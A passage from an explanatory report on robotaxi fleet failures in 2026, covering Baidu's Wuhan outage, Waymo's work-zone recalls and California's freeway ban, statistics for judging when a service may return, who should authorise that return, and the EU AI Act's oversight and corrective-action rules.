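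The doors still opened, but some passengers did not want to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Local media reported that some stayed in their cars for nearly two hours. Police said that nobody was injured. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published a hundred days later, describes cars stopped on the city's ring roads and says several drivers could not avoid rear-ending them. 김's *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (2026) also mentions collisions and reports that the emergency call function failed in some cars.

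One passenger told reporters that the system repeatedly cut off the emergency call and that it took more than 20 calls to the customer line to reach anyone. Another got through in about 15 seconds, heard that there was a network fault, and got out. An emergency button that depends on the same network or call centre as everything else is likely to be least reliable when a whole fleet has stopped.

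In a preliminary finding, the police gave the cause only as a "system failure". The July commentary says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered their instruction to stop where they were. An August news item, 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), also calls it a cloud failure. This explanation fits what the passenger heard about the network, but it is not an official finding. In April, a city transport official promised that the investigation's results would be public. By early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its remedies.

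If the cloud explanation is right, the cars lost remote help but may still have had working cameras, brakes and steering. With those, they might have reached the next exit. According to the July commentary, a draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, would require an automated vehicle to carry out a reasonable response with its own systems if communication becomes unstable or remote assistance fails.

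The outage also had consequences for companies whose cars had not stopped. In late April, The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that China had stopped issuing permits for Level 4 vehicles. According to the report, three national agencies had met officials from cities with robotaxis or pilot schemes and called for local reviews. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* said that companies could not enlarge their fleets, start new pilots or enter new cities, but noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the story.

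Permits appear to have resumed after about three months. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reported the change on 23 July. In the same month, *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reported that the company Momenta had a test licence in Shenzhen. By October, the carmaker Xpeng had a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (China Economic Review, 2026).

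Apollo Go's return to Wuhan has been slower. It stopped taking orders citywide on 1 April. In early August people could again hail cars in three outer districts, although no car came for users in one of them. On 27 November, 虎嗅网 reported in *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026) that service had gradually resumed in some areas and that, according to local officials, the company was running road tests to prepare for a phased return of commercial pilots. The service had therefore returned only in part by then, and it may not have been carrying paying passengers.

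Starting in quieter districts restricts the operating domain, much as closing west-facing pavements would for the rover. Fewer drivers would have to get around stopped cars if the connection were lost again, but another loss would be no less likely.

### Correlated stopping

Engineers usually assess the safety of a stop one car at a time, asking whether the car is visible, whether others can pass it and how soon help can arrive. The answers depend on the rest of the road working normally, so they can all be wrong when many cars stop together.

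A recovery team sized for independent stops can be overwhelmed when many vehicles stop for the same reason. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, each of which has to stop in traffic once in 1,000 hours of driving and waits half an hour for recovery. If the stops are independent, an average of 0.5 cars are stopped at any moment, ten are almost never stopped at once, and three tow trucks would usually be enough. But if the cloud connection fails and hundreds of cars stop within a minute, three trucks can't recover them quickly, even though the average rate of stops over the year may hardly change.

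*Correlated stopping* means that many machines stop for the same reason at about the same time. In San Francisco the shared cause was a problem with the traffic lights. In Wuhan it was apparently a service that every car depended on. A faulty software update could stop cars in several cities at once.

The harm also grows faster than the number of cars. On a road with two lanes in each direction, one stopped car leaves a lane open. A second beside it closes that side of the road, and traffic backs up into junctions that no robotaxi has blocked, which delays tow trucks, police and ambulances. In images of the December jams, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so a car that was ready to leave might have had to wait for the one blocking it.

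A company can look for these shared causes in advance, for instance by disconnecting a group of test cars from the cloud on a closed road. It can also give the cars different instructions for isolated and widespread trouble. A lone car with a sensor that may be faulty might stop in its lane, but a car that has only lost its connection could continue at low speed to the next side street. Each car has to be able to make that decision on its own, because a central computer can't coordinate disconnected cars.

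### The queue for remote help

The December backlog follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, and together clear 40 a minute. On a normal day 30 requests arrive each minute, so the workers are busy three quarters of the time and cars rarely wait long. If 100 requests arrive each minute when the lights go out, the queue grows by 60 requests a minute.

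| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Further wait for the newest request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1.5 minutes |
| 5 | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| 10 | 600 | 15 minutes |

If the surge ends after ten minutes, the last car waits another 15 minutes for its answer. These figures are illustrative because Waymo has not published its own, but the pattern does not depend on them. A team that has kept up easily for months can fall far behind when demand exceeds its capacity for a few minutes.

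The calculation assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate. In practice, a waiting car makes no further requests, so the queue can never be longer than the fleet. This limit does little to protect other road users, because the queue stops growing only when most of the fleet has stopped moving.

To keep up with 100 requests a minute, the company would need 50 workers, 30 of whom would have very little to do on an ordinary day. It could instead reduce the number of requests, as Waymo's update is meant to do. A 60 per cent cut would bring the surge down to 40 a minute, which 20 workers could just handle, though random bursts would still cause some waiting.

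The order in which workers answer requests also matters. Smith suspects that the industry has inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. Suppose ten robotaxis are lined up at a dark junction and the front car was the last to ask for help. If workers answer requests in the order they came in, they approve nine cars that cannot move. By the time the front car leaves, the traffic has changed and the other nine may have to ask again. Answering the front car first would clear the line with far less work, but the software would have to treat the ten cars as one problem.

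### The case for stopping anyway

Defenders of the stop can point out that it did most of what its designers wanted. Police reported no injuries in Wuhan, although at least 100 cars stopped, some of them on major roads. An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily thought the cars had probably triggered a safety self-check, and called the stop a deliberate protective measure. A hundred cars that kept driving at speed with an unknown fault could have done far more harm.

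This is a good argument about the first seconds after a fault, but the injury record supports it only weakly. Even if the stops in Wuhan had been independent, no injuries in 100 of them would be consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with an injury in about 3 per cent of stops. The evidence is weaker still because the stops were not independent: they all happened on one evening in one city's traffic. A count of injuries in collisions also leaves out a patient whose ambulance arrives late.

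The danger of standing still depends greatly on the speed of the traffic behind. Exponent, drawing on earlier research, estimates that drivers take about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver who responds in 2.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 27 m to stop from 30 km/h but 97 m from 80 km/h. A stopped robotaxi with its hazard lights on is easy to avoid in a side street, but drivers on an elevated ring road may see it too late if it is just beyond a bend.

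The length of the stop matters too. Suppose that a car unsure about a junction has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision if it crosses and pulls over, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being hit for each minute it waits in its lane. If a remote worker answers within 30 seconds, waiting is at least 20 times safer than crossing. The two risks are equal at ten minutes, so if the last car in the queue for remote help waits 15 minutes, crossing would have been safer. Nobody has published the real probabilities, but any company that relies on remote help could estimate them from its own records.

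Stopping a car gives time for a better decision, so the case for stopping is strongest when a person or system makes that decision soon. After a collision, that means checking under the car before it moves. If the car has only lost its connection, it may be able to creep to the roadside by itself.

### Stops that manufacturers may not have to report

Regulators can compare these risks only if companies report unsafe stops as well as failures to stop. The draft of UN Regulation 185 would not have required manufacturers to report stops completed in unsafe places or conflicts with other road users on the way to a stop, as SAE pointed out in an April comment recorded by GlobalAutoRegs.

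Under that draft, a car that stopped on a Wuhan ring road and stayed there could have counted as a success. The Cruise taxi also reached a standstill, but it dragged a person during the manoeuvre. Most rules would have required a report of the collision because someone was hurt, but the same unnecessary movement with nobody under the car might not have appeared in a regulator's figures.

The approved regulation may require different reporting from the draft. A useful report would give the location and duration of each stop, the speed of the surrounding traffic, and how many other cars from the same fleet had stopped nearby. Companies already log nearly all of this.

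## What evidence should allow a return, and who decides

In 2026, Waymo withdrew its freeway service after a failure, repaired it and resumed it, but the service then failed again in much the same way. US recall law required the company to describe its repair publicly, so outsiders can see some of the grounds for the return.

### Two withdrawals in one year

In April, Waymo's driverless taxis drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix, once on the 11th and five times on the 19th. The company's Field Safety Committee began a review on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved its handling of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until Waymo had found and addressed the root causes. Waymo describes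 these events and restrictions in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and amended on 2 July.

According to the filing, the cars had failed to recognise the work zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The first error requires better perception, but a car that recognises a row of cones as a closure and still drives into it to get away from a slow lorry needs different priorities.

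On 1 June a second internal body, the Safety Board, asked for more information, and a week later it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. Waymo owns all of them, so the recall meant sending them new software. The update began on 16 June and had reached every driverless car by 29 June. According to the filing, Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, but *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the return to late July. The dates may differ because the company reopened the freeways in stages.

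The cars were entering closed lanes again by autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. The last three happened three days after a further repair, a software update on 6 November meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

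The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited an incident in which three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. This was probably the 9 November incident, although Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates it to 5 November, before the update. The DMV also cited a car on Interstate 280 that tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

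On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. A DMV spokesman told KQED that the company's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then paused freeway trips in its other markets too. It had offered them in five areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

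On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars that did not stay stopped when police were directing traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had already corrected with new software. The other was for a fault involving closed freeway lanes. Rivers reported on 30 November that Waymo was still working on a permanent fix for the freeway fault and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

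### The grounds for the summer return

In the first version of the NHTSA report, dated 17 June, Waymo promised software that would help its cars avoid work zones and notice when they were inside one, and additional operating procedures. According to the more detailed July version, the new software recognises work zones better, gives them more appropriate priority over other hazards, slows the car when it may be in one, and improves its response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo had also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote workers do more for a car that had entered one.

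Waymo's filing describes the repair but gives no test results. Waymo did not state how many work zones the new software had passed, on real roads or in simulation, or give a failure rate from before or after the repair. It also did not state what standard the software had to meet or which person or committee approved the return. The company may well have had good test results, but outsiders could not judge them.

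The federal regulator, NHTSA, did not have to judge them either. Its letter acknowledging the June recall did not approve the remedy. American manufacturers choose and release their own remedies, and the agency can investigate later if it suspects that one is inadequate. In a separate recall over flooded roads, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a permanent remedy. NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing that remedy, which is less than asking for proof that it works.

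The safety engineer Phil Koopman had warned in June that incidents might continue after a repair. His *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* counted the work zones as the third hazard, along with flooded roads and stopped school buses, for which Waymo had kept operating after a quick fix and then had more incidents. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that cars waiting for a school bus could set off again while its lights were still flashing. Koopman asked what had changed to make the next quick fix more believable. He also asked, without evidence from inside the company, whether the difficulty came from a switch to end-to-end machine learning, in which one network handles most of the path from sensors to steering. Such a switch would make it harder for engineers to correct one behaviour without disturbing others.

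The autumn failures supported Koopman's doubts about the June repair, but it may still have made entries rarer without eliminating them. Alternatively, a later change may have brought the fault back, since Waymo's newly built cars receive the latest software release and the fleet was probably running a different version by October. The November recalls also covered a sixth generation of the driving system, which the June recall had not. To choose between these explanations, an outsider would need to know how many closures the cars passed correctly before and after each change.

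### California's conditions for lifting the restriction

Waymo cannot end California's restriction on its freeway service just by releasing another update. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, the company has to show that it has taken effective corrective action. Its evidence must show that the cars detect and respond safely to work zones, emergency vehicles and anything else they may meet in their operating domain. The DMV will review the measures and decide whether to lift the restriction. The restriction stays if the DMV finds remaining deficiencies or if new information shows that the hazard persists.

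The burden is therefore on Waymo to prove that its cars are safe enough. The conditions also cover more than the fault that triggered the order, so a car that recognised every cone but tried to get past a police roadblock would still fail. The DMV has not announced an acceptable failure rate, a number of test passages or a timetable. Unlike post-trip reviews at nuclear plants, its announced conditions do not require an explanation of the cause.

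California's revised 2026 permit rules let the DMV restrict a permit as well as suspend or revoke it. In 2023, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permit. Its restriction on Waymo bars driverless cars from freeways but still allows them on surface streets, where Waymo says it provides more than half a million trips a week. The restriction covers both of Waymo's driverless permits, one for commercial service and one for testing. Waymo can still collect evidence on freeways, but only with a trained specialist in the car, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

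Since July 2026, the state's police have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to a company when they see its driverless car break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice on to the DMV, so the regulator learns of some failures that the company's own monitoring may have missed.

A regulator that can restrict a service can act more readily than one that can only close it, because a mistaken restriction does less damage. But a restriction works only if the cars can reliably identify where it applies. Waymo's measures in April were meant to deal with closures, but seven cars entered closed lanes a month later. A ban on all freeways is cruder but much easier to enforce, because a car can identify a freeway from its map more reliably than it can detect a closed lane.

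### How many clean passages are enough

Suppose the DMV asked Waymo to show that its cars enter fewer than one closed work zone in every 1,000 they pass. As with the rover's clean retries, the chance of *n* independent passages without an entry is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the true chance of an entry. The highest failure rate still consistent with a clean record, at the 95 per cent confidence level, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

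(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. To get the upper limit below 1 in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 passages with no entry at all. If a few entries occur, the company can still meet the target, but it needs a longer record:

| Entries observed | Passages needed to show fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,700 |
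| 2 | About 6,300 |
| 3 | About 7,800 |

Fifty test cars that each passed four closures a night would complete 3,000 passages in 15 nights. The specialist in each car would normally take over before the car reached the cones, so someone would have to decide each time whether it would have driven through them. The cautious rule is to count every takeover as an entry unless a simulation clearly shows otherwise.

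A target of 1 in 1,000 may also be far too lenient for a large fleet. Suppose, for illustration, that Waymo's cars passed 500 freeway closures a day in the autumn. They would have passed 20,000 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, with 11 entries. That is about one in 1,800, so the fleet that California called an imminent hazard would have met the target. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, Waymo would need 30,000 clean passages, or 150 nights with the same fifty test cars. A regulator should therefore derive the target from the number of entries a year that road workers should have to tolerate.

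The same method applies to waiting time. Eight incidents in the 37 days up to 6 November is about one every four and a half days. If the update that day had changed nothing, there would still have been an even chance of no incident in the next three days, so a lack of incidents by 9 November could not have shown whether the update worked. With the same amount of driving each day, it would have taken two weeks without an incident to show at the 95 per cent level that the rate had fallen at all, and four weeks to show that it had halved.

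Real passages are not independent, which makes these figures too optimistic. Waymo's incidents came in groups, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. The cars run the same software, so if one misreads a closure, the next car along will probably misread it too. Suppose the 3,000 clean passages consist of 30 passes through each of 100 closures. A rough correction used in survey statistics divides the number of trials by

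1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of passes per closure and *ρ* is the correlation between passes through the same closure. With *ρ* = 0.5, the 3,000 passages carry about as much information as 194 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1 to about 1.5 per cent. If the cars always behaved identically at the same closure, it would be 3 per cent. A test programme therefore gains more from new closures than from repeated passes through old ones, and it has to include awkward ones: at night, in rain, with cones knocked over or with police waving traffic through.

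Waymo could reasonably object that a strict standard keeps passengers out of safer cars, but this is a better argument for reopening freeways where there are no road works than for lowering the standard near them. The company says its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that holds on freeways, every month of withdrawal moves some passengers into more dangerous cars, although they can still take Waymo's slower routes on surface streets. But the figure is an average over all of Waymo's driverless miles, so it is weak evidence about the danger to someone resurfacing a lane at night, who gets no benefit from the trip. Safely reopening only the freeways without road works would require a reliable list of closures.

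### Evidence from before a change

These calculations apply only to a single version of the software. If Waymo drove 2,000 clean passages, changed its network and then drove 1,000 more, it could not simply add the two counts, because the first 2,000 were driven by a network that is no longer in use.

Earlier evidence still has some value if engineers can measure how much the change altered. Let *p*₁ be the failure rate of the old version, *p*₂ that of the new one, and *d* the share of passages on which the two versions drive differently. Wherever the new version fails, either the old one fails in the same way or the two drive differently, so

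*p*₂ ≤ *p*₁ + *d*.

Suppose the old version had 3,000 clean passages, and engineers then run both versions on 3,000 other recorded passages and find no difference in their driving. The first result puts an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on the old version's failure rate, and the second puts the same limit on *d*, the rate at which the versions differ, each with 95 per cent confidence. The new version's failure rate is then below 0.2 per cent, with at least 90 per cent confidence, since either limit could be wrong. If the two versions differ on 60 of the recordings, *d* is about 2 per cent and the limit on the new version's failure rate is too high to be of much use. The engineers then have to examine those 60 cases. If they judge the new version right in all of them, it was never both different and wrong, and the limit returns to 0.2 per cent.

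This method works best for changes that were not supposed to affect the behaviour being checked. When Waymo adjusts how its cars merge, it can use the comparison to show that they still treat cones as before. But if it repairs how they treat cones, the new version should drive differently at closures, where the old version failed. Waymo then needs new evidence about closures, though it can keep much of its evidence about merging.

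A company that updates its software every few weeks may never complete 30,000 passages with one version. It can keep the version used on freeways fixed while it changes the rest, or make a smaller part of the system responsible for staying out of closed lanes. For example, a separate program could check the planned path against a list of closures and the output of a simple cone detector. This program could stay the same through many updates of the main network, so its earlier test results would still apply. Simplex divides the work in the same way. The check fails if the list is out of date and the detector misses the cones.

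### What replay and simulation can add

Replaying recorded failures is the easiest way to get new evidence. Waymo has at least 24 from 2026 (13 in the spring and 11 in the autumn), and engineers can run each candidate version on all of them. A version must pass on every recording to be ready, but passing is not sufficient.

Simulation can produce many passages, including rare combinations of conditions. A simulator can move the cones, change the weather, add a lorry that hides the first warning sign, and run a million passages overnight. By the rule of three, a million clean passages would put the failure rate below 3 in a million, but only for the kinds of closure and error that the simulator reproduces. If a fifth of real entries depend on something it leaves out, such as glare from a wet cone, no number of simulated passages will reveal them.

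Engineers can test the simulator by loading the old software and recreating the known failures. If the old software drives correctly through a simulated copy of the Burlingame closure, a clean result there with the new software is not evidence of a fix. If all 24 failures recur, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the simulator reproduces at least 88 per cent of such failures, assuming the failures are independent. They came in groups, so the true confidence is lower. A simulator that passes this check is still very useful for finding flaws, because one simulated entry that engineers can confirm on a test track is enough to stop a release.

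Real driving, simulation and replay are therefore hard to combine into one number. A reviewer can instead use replay to check that the new version handles the known failures, simulation to search for new ones, and supervised driving to estimate how often the cars fail at closures that nobody chose in advance. All three should give acceptable results before the cars return without a specialist, and the first driverless trips should be few, as in any staged release.

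### Who may authorise the return

Different people or programs can make different decisions. The ones that can decide quickly usually have little information about the cause, and the people who know most about it usually want the system back in service.

| Who decides | Time needed | Best information | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Less than a second | Distances, speeds and the state of the sensors | No stake of its own, but the developer chose its thresholds |
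| On-site operator | Seconds to minutes | The scene, including what the sensors miss | Wants work to resume, and may have caused the stop |
| Remote operator | Seconds, or many minutes when requests surge | Camera images and the vehicle's reports | Works for the company and has other vehicles waiting |
| Developer | Hours to months | Logs, training data and test results | Loses revenue while the system is out of service |
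| Independent reviewer | Weeks to months | What the developer shares, and experience of other systems | May depend on the developer for fees and access |
| Regulator | Days to withdraw a system, often months to restore it | Company filings, police reports and other companies' records | Gets more blame for an accident than for a delay |

Most of these times are estimates, but the Waymo case provides some real ones. The company's committee acted within a day of the incidents on 19 April and 18 May, although it did not meet until nine days after the first incident in Phoenix. California's restriction took effect two days after the entry on 9 November. So an outside authority can withdraw a system nearly as fast as its developer can, but restoring it takes longer because the authority has to assess evidence it did not produce.

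An authority that may remove the learned component does not always need the power to return it. Wrongly removing it from a machine that can stop safely loses some time, so designers can let the monitor, the operator, the developer and the regulator each remove it alone. Each should also be able to veto a return on the question it can answer. The monitor can check that the machine is inside its recoverable region, and an operator can check that nobody is standing in front of it. The developer's tests are needed to check whether a retrained network still has its old fault. The public also has an interest in how much risk remains, and a company that earns fares from the machine should not decide that alone.

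The return to normal operation can rely on the monitor alone after a brief lapse that the fallback controller handled easily, as it does for the small rover that backs away from an obstacle and resumes. After an unexplained failure that recurs across a fleet, the developer should not be the only judge. Koopman observed that in all three of Waymo's failed quick fixes, a recall followed only after prominent news stories, despite earlier incidents spread over weeks or months, but cautioned that correlation is not causation. Even so, nobody outside the company could have known at the time whether it was waiting for more evidence or only acting once the incidents drew public attention.

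Remote operators are poorly placed to release a whole fleet, because a shared fault makes every car request help at once, as happened in the San Francisco blackout. They also judge cars one at a time. An operator who sees one taxi beside a row of cones can guide it out, but does not see that two others made the same mistake that night. The developer's staff need to review the incidents as a group and decide whether operators may still release individual cars.

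An independent reviewer or regulator also needs to see the attempts that failed. Suppose each new release still enters one work zone in 1,000. A single release has a 5 per cent chance of avoiding 3,000 in a row by luck. If the developer tests ten such releases and submits the first to pass, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. The developer can prevent this by registering each test before it starts, with the software version, the roads, the number of passages and the rule for counting interventions. FDA's change control plans for medical devices apply the same principle by fixing the acceptance criteria before retraining.

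The reviewer should also choose some of the test cases. If Waymo selects all the closures, it may, even in good faith, choose those its engineers have thought about, which its software is most likely to handle. A highway authority knows where next month's road works will be and could pick closures at random without telling the engineers. The regulator would then need few technical staff of its own, which matters because the people who best understand the system mostly work for the company.

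### Stopping and corrective action under the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act deals with recovery in several articles on *high-risk* systems, which include AI that serves as a safety component in water or electricity supply, and AI in many medical devices. Article 14 requires designers to let people oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to override its output or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". They must also remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, as when an operator approves hundreds of false alarms in a row.

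Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans as one possible means, so it does not require every system to have a degraded mode. If a system keeps learning in service, its designers must also limit the risk that its biased outputs feed back into its later training. This would apply to a network that retrains while a fallback controller drives.

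Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately bring it into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. After a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that retrained its network on the night of the incident and overwrote the old weights could easily break that rule.

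The Act does not set a general test for switching a disabled system back on. The closest provision is Article 43, which requires a new *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. Changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment. For some products an outside body carries out the assessment, so an independent reviewer has a formal role in the return. Restarting a system or rolling it back to an assessed version would probably not require a new assessment, even if the fault remained.

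These duties do not yet bind most of the systems they describe. In 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Road vehicles and aircraft have their own approval laws, so most of the Act does not apply to them directly. When the European Commission writes new technical rules under those laws, it must take the requirements in Articles 14 and 15 into account, but it need not consider the duty of corrective action in Article 20. A robotaxi company in Europe that repaired its software after a series of work-zone incidents would therefore have to consult vehicle law and the authority that approved its cars about the conditions for returning to service.
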